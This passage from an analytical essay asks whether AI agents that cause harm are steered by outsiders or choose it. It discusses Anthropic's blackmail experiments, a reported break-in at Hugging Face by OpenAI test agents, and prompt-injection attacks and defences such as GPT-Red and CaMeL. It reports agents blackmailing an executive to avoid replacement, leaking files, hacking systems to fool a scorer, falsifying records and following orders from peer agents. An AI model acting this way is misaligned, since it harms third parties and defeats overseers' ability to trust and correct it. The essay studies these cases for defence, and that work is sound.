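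In another experiment by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. They suggest that the added sentence, which named the explosive, may have made the model recognise what it was translating, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Either would explain the refusal without assuming that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, which is the naive reading of the result. The same could happen with the payroll file, because telling the assistant that the recipient already has it also draws attention to what it is. A careful experimenter would compare this sentence with one that mentions the employees' bank details just as prominently but doesn't imply that the recipient already has the file.

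### Where the goal comes from

Removing an outsider's text and running the assistant again isn't enough to show whether he steered it. We would expect the assistant to leave the file alone in Cases 1 to 5, but also in Case 6, because without the supplier's message there is no ticket to close. The supplier never asked for the file, though his message gave the assistant an occasion to send it. A more informative test would vary the occasion, for example by having the user herself remark that the import is still broken. If the assistant still sends the file, the supplier's wording had little to do with it.

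The experimenter can also block the route, for example by having the mail system reject the attachment. An assistant that is trying to close the ticket may then paste the records into the message or put them in a shared folder. We have no reason to expect the string in Case 1 to produce such a workaround. But a diligent assistant in Case 2 might also look for another way, since it thinks the user wants the file sent. Persistence is therefore evidence that the assistant is pursuing some goal, but it doesn't show whose goal it is.

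To find that out, we have to change what the people involved want. If the forged order in Case 2 asks for last month's newsletter instead, we would expect the assistant to send it, because it is following the outsider's words. In Case 6, the supplier could add that he doesn't need anything confidential. If the assistant still attaches the payroll file, it is serving neither him nor the woman who asked it to deal with her mail.

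Steering and choosing can also occur together. Suppose the argument in Case 5 convinces the assistant. It was already trying to look after the firm's staff, it sends the file because this seems to protect them, and it would try another way if the attachment failed. So it chooses the act. The outsider wanted the file and would not have got it without his e-mail, so he also steered the assistant. Similarly, a man whose friend talks him into a robbery still chooses to commit it.

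A dishonest supplier could even arrange this in Case 6. If he had noticed that assistants of this kind will hand over almost anything to close a ticket, he could deliberately report a failed import and wait for the assistant to do the same for him.

### Harm that nobody urged

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment in which models did harm without anyone suggesting it. The researchers put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies, with access to e-mail and a harmless business goal. In one scenario, the model learned from the e-mails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. In another scenario, closer to the payroll cases, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

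The researchers ran a control in which the company had no plan to replace the model and the model's business goal didn't conflict with the company's plans. None of the models blackmailed anyone. We would expect this if the blackmail was a means to an end, since in the control it had nothing to achieve.

The scenario left the models few other ways to protect their goal, so the rates can't be used to predict how models behave in ordinary use. Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models no longer blackmail anyone in this experiment. This is encouraging, but newer models are likely to recognise such a famous scenario. An incident outside a simulation provides better evidence about more recent systems.

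### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what the agents did and what they wrote in their reasoning. The investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts.

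Because of a mistake in the test, an estimated 30% to 40% of its target programs could not be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks usually started looking for a way to cheat. They were supposed to work alone, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR attributes about 95% of the attacking agents to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

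The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flag for any task. They believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. METR found that this, more than stealing answers, seemed to be the main purpose of the attack.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the flags the agents already had would have passed. An agent that knew this would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face. Under the intention test, then, the agents fairly clearly intended to get a passing score and to get into Hugging Face's systems as a means to it, while the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. One coordinating agent had hoped those systems were connected to the test programs. It seems to have lost interest when other agents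 found no connection, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

METR's transcripts contain strong evidence that agents often recognised they were doing something unintended, and many wrote that the attack was out of scope. This contradicts an early report in Fortune (2026) that the models may not have considered their work cheating. METR describes one agent that called the attack malicious and did not take part. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

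#### Did the joiners choose, obey or get convinced?

METR had AI systems label the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. An agent could have several motives. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
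| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

On these figures, obedience can't explain why most of the agents joined. Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while nearly all wanted something that would help them pass. Messages from other agents still carried a good deal of authority on the board. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Another agent asked the board for consent to e-mail the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the plan when one agent vetoed it as social engineering.

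Nobody had given the board any authority. An agent's fellow agents are neither its user nor its developer, so they are outsiders by the definition used here. A joiner that treated an assignment from one of them as binding made much the same mistake as the assistant in Case 2. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that agents had learned in training to collaborate with one another in certain cases, but METR didn't investigate whether this explains the joiners' obedience.

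Other agents seem to have joined because their peers had. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and participation then climbed quickly to over 90%. A sensible planner that wanted to get in might have joined because of that confirmation. But one agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing, and the second reason is social proof, as in the Wharton experiments.

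The clearest attempts at persuasion were about a different decision, whether to volunteer for experiments that could ruin the agent's own task. One agent had promised to take down its own test program and then tried to put this off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its score was already worthless because it had seen the flag too early, while the result could save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against the idea, weighed the benefit to the group against its own loss, and decided to go ahead, though METR isn't certain that it went ahead.

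The argument depended on the same false belief about the scorer, which the agent making it apparently shared, so this wasn't deception. The reluctant agent does seem to have been convinced, since it repeated the reasons and acted, or at least decided, against its first inclination. Agents could also weigh such reasons and refuse. One called off a risky experiment it had planned itself after estimating a benefit of less than 5% and a risk of perhaps more than 20%. But no one tested whether a worse argument would have worked as well. The recruiter also applied pressure, and its target had made a promise, which was the strongest of the seven influences tested at Wharton.

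METR couldn't run such a test. OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident, so the investigators couldn't copy an agent as it was just before it joined and give it a different message.

There is some evidence, however, that these agents would attack other systems to finish a task even when no other agent urged them on. OpenAI traces the behaviour back to May, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it couldn't reach. It tried to break into a shared software store to get internet access, four days before any agent left a message there for others. A few days later, another agent looked for a missing file using a Hugging Face password that someone had exposed online. The message board made the attack much larger, because one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others.

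Most joiners probably chose the attack, and the board also steered many of them into it. A few may have been convinced, but the evidence for that comes mostly from arguments about self-sacrifice.

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and its technical report calls them an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluations. "Unintended" is accurate if it refers to what OpenAI wanted, but the agents had planned the break-in over several days, and at least 20% of those METR studied also showed interest in falsifying their own records. In the cases METR saw, their aim was to fool the automated scorer, whereas the agents in Gray Swan's Arena concealed things because attackers told them to.

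### Resisting outsiders and refusing users

Being steered into harm and choosing it seem to be different weaknesses, since a model can resist the first and still do the second. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted nearly all single attempts on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, yet instances of the same model joined the attack on Hugging Face without anyone having planted instructions. The two settings differ a great deal, though, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work.

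Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, are a closer comparison. It matched or beat Opus 5 on the injection tests Anthropic reported. But when users asked it to use its tools maliciously, it refused less often than any other model Anthropic compared it with. For Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties.

This contrast is less surprising because a model scores well on an injection test by doing what its user asks and ignoring instructions from anyone else. An assistant that always obeyed its user would get full marks, and would also help that user rob somebody. It would be safe in Case 2, but dangerous if the outsider used it through his own account.

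Agreeing to a malicious request isn't quite choosing harm either, because the goal comes from the user. Neither kind of test measures how an assistant will act in Case 6, where nobody makes a request to obey or refuse. A firm that looks only at injection scores could therefore pick an assistant that ignores every forged order but gives away the payroll file to close a ticket.

### Does training steer too?

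One could object that the agents at OpenAI didn't choose anything, since training made them what they are. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents had an earlier message board and unintended access to the internet. If a stranger's e-mail can take away an assistant's choice, training might seem to take away far more of it.

Derk Pereboom makes a related argument about people in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). He imagines four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists produce Plum's selfish reasoning by remote control, moment by moment. In the second, they program him once, at the start of his life. In the third, a strict upbringing replaces the scientists. In the fourth, there are only ordinary causes, in a world where every event follows from earlier ones. Plum thinks the same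 thoughts each time. Pereboom claims that Plum isn't responsible in the first version and that no difference between one version and the next changes this, so he isn't responsible in the fourth either.

Adapted to language models, the argument might go like this:

1. An assistant doesn't choose harm if someone produces the harmful act by changing its hidden states as it runs.
2. Training doesn't differ from this in any way that matters.
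3. Every disposition a language model has comes from training.
4. So no language model ever chooses harm.

The third premise is close enough to true. Prompts also give models goals, as GPT-4's prompt did with the banana, but a model follows prompts because of how it was trained.

Whether the first premise holds depends on what the change does. If the added numbers produce the tool call regardless of what else is in the stream, it would be strange to say that the assistant chose anything. But somebody could steer the assistant so that it cares more about open tickets, and leave it to weigh that against confidentiality. This is closer to Pereboom's story, in which Plum still reasons. Some philosophers accept that Plum is responsible even under remote control.

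The second premise is the weakest. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) offers a basis for a reply. On their account, people are responsible for actions that come from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. The mechanism must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an intelligible pattern. It must also be able to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise, though it need not do so every time.

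Training can produce a mechanism like that, and a meaningless string bypasses it. The Hugging Face agents often recognised moral reasons but mostly carried on anyway. Occasionally they acted on those reasons, as when one stayed out of the attack or another vetoed the e-mail. Fischer and Ravizza require regular recognition of moral reasons but only some capacity to react to them, so agents like these could plausibly meet the condition.

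The agents are less likely to meet the ownership condition. For Fischer and Ravizza, a mechanism becomes someone's own when he comes to see himself as the source of what he does and as a fair target for other people's praise and anger. A model can produce sentences that express this view of itself, but nobody knows whether anything in the model corresponds to those sentences. If nothing does, the agents weren't morally responsible on this account.

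That still wouldn't show that no model ever chooses. Pereboom argues that nobody deserves blame in the most basic sense, but he doesn't deny that people deliberate and choose. Step 4 therefore needs the further claim that nobody can choose without deserving blame. The definition of choosing harm doesn't depend on blame, and an assistant can meet it wherever its goal came from, just as a man brought up by thieves can choose to steal.

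Another difference is that developers often get something they didn't want, whereas Pereboom's neuroscientists produce exactly the reasoning that leads to the murder. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that other researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the far end of the level, so the program learned to run to the end. When the researchers put the coin right in front of it, it ran to the end anyway, so collecting the coin had never been its aim. Pereboom could reply that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine with no designer had manipulated him by accident. He may be right about Plum, but whether someone planned the result matters a great deal when we ask which of the people involved should answer for it.

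### Who is responsible

The attacker in Cases 1 to 5 intended the leak and is responsible for it whichever route he used. If the assistant knew nothing, the act counts as the attacker's, as it does in criminal law when someone acts through an innocent agent. If the assistant in Case 5 was convinced and chose to send the file, a human in its place would share the blame as an accomplice. But a court can't fine or imprison an assistant, and it would make little sense to reduce the attacker's guilt because he argued well. Case 6 has no attacker, unless the supplier was trying to get the file.

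When a model chooses harm, the developer is the most responsible, because the tendency came from training and only the developer can change it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI therefore shouldn't be treated like the attacker in Case 2, but it may still have been careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI acknowledges in its own report that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

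How much of this is a fault in training depends on why the agents joined. If they mostly pursued a passing score by any means, the developer rewarded the wrong thing. If they mostly obeyed one another, the developer taught them to collaborate without teaching them whose orders to follow. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind the behaviour in serious incidents, and the training and deployment conditions that produced those motives. When an outsider steers a model, the developer bears less of the blame, and how much it bears depends on how easy the attack was and what it had told its customers about the risk.

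Deployers, such as the firm in the payroll cases, decide what an assistant can open and where it can send things. In the steered cases, the firm let strangers' text reach an assistant that could mail everyone's bank details without asking anyone. For Case 6, we would also want to know what the firm had told the assistant to aim for. If its instructions rated the assistant by how many tickets it closed, the firm supplied much of the goal. OpenAI was both developer and deployer during the ExploitGym tests, so it bears both shares of the responsibility.

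Pereboom's argument makes less difference here than we might expect. If a model's training excuses it, the upbringing of the people who trained it excuses them too. Pereboom still thinks we may restrain dangerous people and try to reform them, and a developer can withdraw or retrain a model on the same grounds.

The woman who asked for help with her mail is responsible for very little in any of the six cases. She gave a broad instruction but never saw the message that led to the harm. What she should do next depends on the case. After Case 2, she can delete the outsider's e-mail, and the assistant will be no more dangerous than it was before it arrived. After Case 6, deleting the supplier's message won't help her much, because another open ticket will soon arrive.

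## What defences show about the cause

Developers defend agents in three main ways, and each fits a different explanation of what goes wrong. If outsiders talk agents into harm, agents with better judgement should resist them. If agents mistake an outsider's text for the user's, keeping the two apart should help. And if agents can do too much, developers should limit what they can do.

A defence can work even when the idea behind it is wrong. A firm that cut off its assistant's access to the payroll file would prevent the leak in all six cases without learning why it would have happened. We can usually learn more from the attacks that get past a defence than from the ones it stops.

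### Training against attackers

Training on the instruction hierarchy is the main attempt to improve an agent's judgement. But somebody has to supply the attack messages used in this training, and a model that has learned to resist one set may fail against another.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who had plenty of computing power and could revise each attempt after seeing how the last one had gone. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, often on fixed collections of known attacks. The adaptive attackers beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

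One of the 12 was MetaSecAlign, a model that its developers had trained on examples of prompt injection. The standard attacks on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks worked against it 2% of the time, while a program that searched for new wordings succeeded 96% of the time. Filters that scan text for attacks did little better. The researchers tried four, of which three failed more than 90% of the time and the best failed 71%.

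Another defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, on the theory that attacks work by distracting the model from what the user wanted. Attackers still succeeded more than 95% of the time. They commonly presented the harmful act as a step that the user's own task required, and a reminder of the task does nothing against that. The main problem is evidently not that the model forgets the user's request.

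These attackers had advantages that most outsiders lack, such as access to the filters' confidence scores. An outsider also can't practise on the woman's own assistant, but he can usually subscribe to the same product and practise on that.

#### GPT-Red

Nasr and colleagues think training makes a model meaningfully robust only if the training keeps producing new attacks as the model improves. OpenAI has since tried this. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, using about as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

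In each round of training, software picks an ordinary task for a defending model and one place in it that GPT-Red may rewrite, such as the body of an e-mail. GPT-Red also gets a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. It can try a text on the defender, read the response and revise the text. The software then inserts GPT-Red's final version, and the defender continues its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works and stays within the rules. The defender earns one if it resists and also finishes the user's task, so it gets no reward for refusing to do anything. Both models then learn from the result.

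GPT-Red tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks when it faced only one defender, but with several it learned to probe each defender for its particular weaknesses.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter announcement of the work, compares the finished attacker with people on a copy of the Arena's scenarios. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human participants found one in 13%. Some of that gap comes from the rehearsals. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans without rehearsals and did much better with them. GPT-Red also posed as a trusted administrator and got a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

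OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the Arena scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against the new model. GPT-5.6 resisted forged reasoning 95.9% of the time, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI also reports a failure rate of 0.05% for direct injections, but in those the attacker writes to the model directly, so the figure is of little relevance to the payroll cases.

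OpenAI made all these measurements itself, and on Gray Swan's benchmark repeated attempts still succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol fairly often. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could practise attacks on GPT-5.6, but a successor that trains against GPT-5.6 may find more that work.

#### Have the models memorised the attacks?

Critics suspect that models trained to resist attacks have only learned what attacks look like. Wallace and colleagues partly agree, at least about earlier methods, and write that models can quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited training set.

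To find out whether GPT-5.6 had done more than memorise examples, the researchers excluded from its training the more effective half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, whole collections of tasks, and all tasks in which the agent works as a programmer. When tested on this material, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. A model that had only memorised examples would presumably have done worse. GPT-5.6 scored above 97% on several tests closer to its training, but we can't attribute the whole difference to familiarity, because the researchers had deliberately held back some of the hardest attacks.

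GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack from the Arena that the researchers replayed. That is weaker evidence, since a replayed attack can't adapt.

A model could also generalise well without learning who is entitled to give it orders. The goals that Wallace and colleagues list for attacks through tools include leaking data, running untrusted code and deleting files, and a model could learn to resist all of these just by recognising harmful acts. Their examples don't show whether this happened, because GPT-5.6's reasoning often mentions both that a passage is malicious and that it came from a tool, and either could have been enough for it to resist. A better test would use orders that look harmless, like the ones Edelman and colleagues planted successfully. In the part of the training that covers direct injections, GPT-5.6 did have to protect harmless rules, such as how to format an answer,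 so it may also have learned something about who is entitled to give orders.

This training rewards the model for disregarding planted instructions, not for finding the flaw in an outsider's reasons. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's general abilities stayed the same while its resistance rose, and the Arena found only a weak link between resistance and scores on hard science questions. If agents mostly failed because they reasoned badly about what outsiders told them, resistance and reasoning should improve together. On these results, resistance can improve without better reasoning, which counts against the idea that outsiders usually persuade agents to do harm.

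### Keeping the planner away from the mail

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested works by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. The best-known system that does this is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds some detail about its labels.

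1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs this program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from an e-mail or a web page, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model, which has no tools. The reading model returns a value, for example an e-mail address.
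4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value that depends on other values inherits their labels, so an address copied from a stranger's e-mail still counts as the stranger's.
5. Before each tool call, a written policy checks the labels of everything that goes into the call. It allows the call or refuses it, and the system can ask the user in doubtful cases.

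The planning model refers to these values by name and never sees what they contain.

#### The payroll file under CaMeL

In Case 2, the planning model would see only the woman's request to deal with today's mail. It might write a plan to fetch the messages, have the reading model summarise each one, and show her the summaries. The outsider's order reaches the reading model, which may well take it for the woman's own. But the reading model can't open the payroll file or send anything, so the worst it can do is return a misleading summary. CaMeL doesn't prevent confusion about who is speaking, but it makes that confusion much less dangerous.

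This plan is safe partly because it does little. The woman presumably also wants her colleague to get his slides. Suppose that, under the plan, the reading model extracts the file name and address from every message asking for a file, and the interpreter sends the file. The reading model then returns the outsider's order as data, in the form of the payroll file's name and his address.

Willison proposed using separate models in 2023, but Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that the split doesn't prevent this. CaMeL adds the labels to deal with that flaw. The address came from a stranger's e-mail, and the payroll file's label lists who may read it, so a sensible policy would block the call or require the woman's approval.

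The outcome in Case 3 depends on how the outsider forged the message. If he used the finance director's name but gave his own address, the policy should stop the call as before. If the plan looks up the director in the firm's address book, the file goes to the real director. But if the outsider has broken into the director's mailbox, every label is correct and the outsider gets the file. CaMeL checks where the address came from and who may read the file, and neither check can reveal that the director never asked for it.

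Choi and colleagues' forged-data attacks on GPT-5.2 show how much each part of CaMeL contributes. Separating the planning model from the reading model, without any policies, cut the success rate from 49.1% to 25.0%. The attacks that still succeeded made the reading model extract a wrong value, which the plan then used. Adding policies lowered the rate only to 23.1%, which the researchers attributed to a bug that dropped the labels when the reading model extracted something. CaMeL's strict setting, which also tracks when an untrusted value affects whether an action happens at all, stopped every attack.

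#### What it costs

The strict setting also stopped a good deal of ordinary work. The table gives Choi and colleagues' results for four set-ups.

| Defence | Forged-data attacks that worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict setting | 0% | 36.5% |

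*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) shows the same pattern in a newer system. The system also fixes the whole plan before any tool runs, and it extends the labels to anything the agent remembers from one day to the next. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but switching on the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks mainly rejected plans that let outside information determine an important action, which many legitimate tasks require, such as paying the amount on an invoice.

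The drawbacks of these defences also suggest that planted orders are only part of the problem. People often want an agent to act on what strangers write, so no system can treat all such text as irrelevant, and hiding it from the planning model would make the agent less useful. The people who run CaMeL also have to write and maintain its policies. Willison worries about this, and about users who get so many requests for approval that they say yes to everything.

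Later designs try to lower the cost in different ways. Nikolaou and colleagues have software check CaMeL's plan before anything runs. It works through every path the plan could take and tests rules such as

always (agent sends a direct message ⇒ recipient is trusted)

If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and can repair the plan. This avoids wasted work, but it doesn't help with facts known only once a tool runs.

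*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) mainly checks where each action would send something, without relying on a plan. It accepts an address if the user named it or if a tool returned it in a field reserved for addresses, such as the sender of an e-mail. It generally refuses an address that appears only in the body. Another component deletes text that looks like instructions to an agent. In tests with three models on four sets of AgentDojo tasks, the standard attack never succeeded, and the agents got more of their work done under attack than with the other defences tested. One deletion rule targets the exact text that AgentDojo puts around its attacks, so the system may do less well elsewhere.

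Lim and colleagues' guarantee also has a gap in the payroll cases. It assumes that an attacker controls only free text, but an outsider who writes from his own account controls the sender field too. If he got the assistant to reply to him with the payroll file attached, the address check could let the reply through, unless the other component had already deleted his request.

#### Marks that outsiders can't forge

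The random codes in the table are a simpler kind of separation than CaMeL, and they test the diagnosis more cleanly. CaMeL keeps all outside text away from the planning model, so it would stop a meaningless string, a planted order or a clever argument from changing the plan. Its success therefore doesn't show which of these depends on a mistake about the source. With the codes, the model still reads everything, and the only change is in how it can tell genuine data from forged data.

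Choi and colleagues tested a defence against forged buttons on web pages, which had fooled all six of their models. When they replaced the buttons' ordinary numbers with unpredictable codes, forgeries without the right code never worked. When they let the attacker guess the right code, forgeries worked between 60.0% and 100% of the time. The forged text was otherwise the same, so its success depended on the code. This kind of attack clearly works because the model mistakes where the text came from.

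In full office tasks, 28.7% of forgeries worked despite the codes. Most of these added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a list it was adding up.

### Limits on what an agent can do

In its March 2026 post on resisting prompt injection, OpenAI assumes that some attacks will get through. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards, and some of whose customers lie or make threats. The company gives the worker rules but expects that someone will eventually mislead him, so other systems cap the refunds he can give and flag messages that look like phishing.

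OpenAI combines this with source-and-sink analysis, an older method from computer security. An attacker needs both a source, a way to influence the system, and a sink, something the system can do that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. In the payroll cases, the inbox is the source and the assistant's ability to send files is the sink. Letting the assistant send files only within the firm would make it much safer, and so would preventing it from reading strangers' mail.

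ChatGPT also has a check on outgoing data called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when an agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. OpenAI says such cases are rare because its models usually refuse first, but the post gives no figures for how often the check catches a leak.

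Broad limits on an agent's actions leave gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send e-mail, an attacker can have it send confidential data in a plausible-looking message. Progent's narrower restrictions on tool calls more than halved the success rate of attacks using forged data and lowered task completion by only about 5 percentage points, but 22.2% of the attacks still worked. Anthropic's added safeguards for Claude Opus 5 did better in a browser, where no attack in The Space Lab's figures got past them. That result covers all the safeguards together, so we can't tell how much of it came from limits on the agent's actions.

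Unlike the other defences, limits on action can be designed without knowing why an agent goes wrong. A cap on refunds limits the loss whether a worker believed a lie, gave in to a threat or is stealing. A limit could therefore also stop the leak in Case 6, where training the agent to resist outsiders would not help because there is no outsider to resist.

But blocking an action and telling the agent to try something else is riskier in that case, because an agent trying to close the ticket may find another way to send the data.

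### Is prompt injection social engineering?

OpenAI treats prompt injection as social engineering because the most effective real attacks increasingly look like ordinary messages with a plausible story, and filters usually miss them. It concludes that developers should protect agents the way companies protect their staff.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison between prompt injection and social engineering in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about a browser agent. It argues that social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as trust and inattention, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw, the inability of language models to reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. People can learn to be careful, but only the developer can repair a model.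 The Decoder suspects that the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

An example from OpenAI's testing supports this objection. A user asked the agent to write an out-of-office message. While doing so, the agent came across a malicious e-mail and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name. A human secretary might fall for a fake invoice, but she would be unlikely to submit her employer's resignation because an e-mail told her to. Many security researchers would say that the agent was a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing records, and that nobody fooled it.

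The results support parts of each view. If the flaw is technical, attacks should work even when they contain nothing that would persuade a person. Meaningless strings can indeed get past refusal training, and GPT-5.2 accepted forged records with incorrect punctuation. Separating instructions from data should also work better than relying on a model's caution. Against forged data, CaMeL's strict setting did far better than a second model that judged the agent's actions.

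The technical view explains the effects of training less well. The Decoder supported its case with a result for Claude Opus 4.5, against which attacks succeeded more than three times in ten. By July 2026, attacks rarely succeeded against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, although the model still reads everything in one stream. So models can improve a great deal without a new architecture. OpenAI has also trained GPT-5.6 in a way that resembles training staff to resist fraud, which makes the contrast between people, who can learn, and models, which need repair, look weaker.

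OpenAI was right about filters. Choi and colleagues tested one that caught 34.9% of planted instructions and none of the 108 attacks with forged data. OpenAI's comparison also fits Case 3 better than the technical view does. When the outsider writes from the director's own mailbox, the assistant makes no mistake about instructions or labels that an engineer could correct. The firm needs the same safeguards it would need with a human clerk, such as a rule that someone phones the director before a payroll file goes out.

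OpenAI has less support for its claim that an agent has been "convinced" whenever an attack gets past the agent's training. OpenAI's limits on what the agent can do would work equally well if the agent had followed a meaningless string, so their success is no evidence that anyone convinced it. OpenAI also predicts that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human. That may be true of lies and bad arguments, where the model can look for a flaw, but ability and resistance were only weakly linked in the Arena, so there is little reason to expect the same of planted orders.

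Phishing makes the two views harder to separate, because it usually works by forging a source. A clerk who trusts a fake letterhead is mistaken about who is speaking, like the assistant in Case 2. But he can notice that the request is strange or ask a colleague about the letter, and his mistake doesn't depend on whether the forger guessed the right code for a button.

A trick that fools a model can also be reused more widely than one that fools a person, so models need stronger defences. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Companies put up with clerks who are less reliable than that, partly because a story that fools one clerk may not fool the next. Copies of a model are much more alike, so an outsider who finds an e-mail that works on his own copy can send it to every firm that uses the same assistant.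 A firm should therefore limit what its assistant can do more tightly than it would limit an equally careful clerk.
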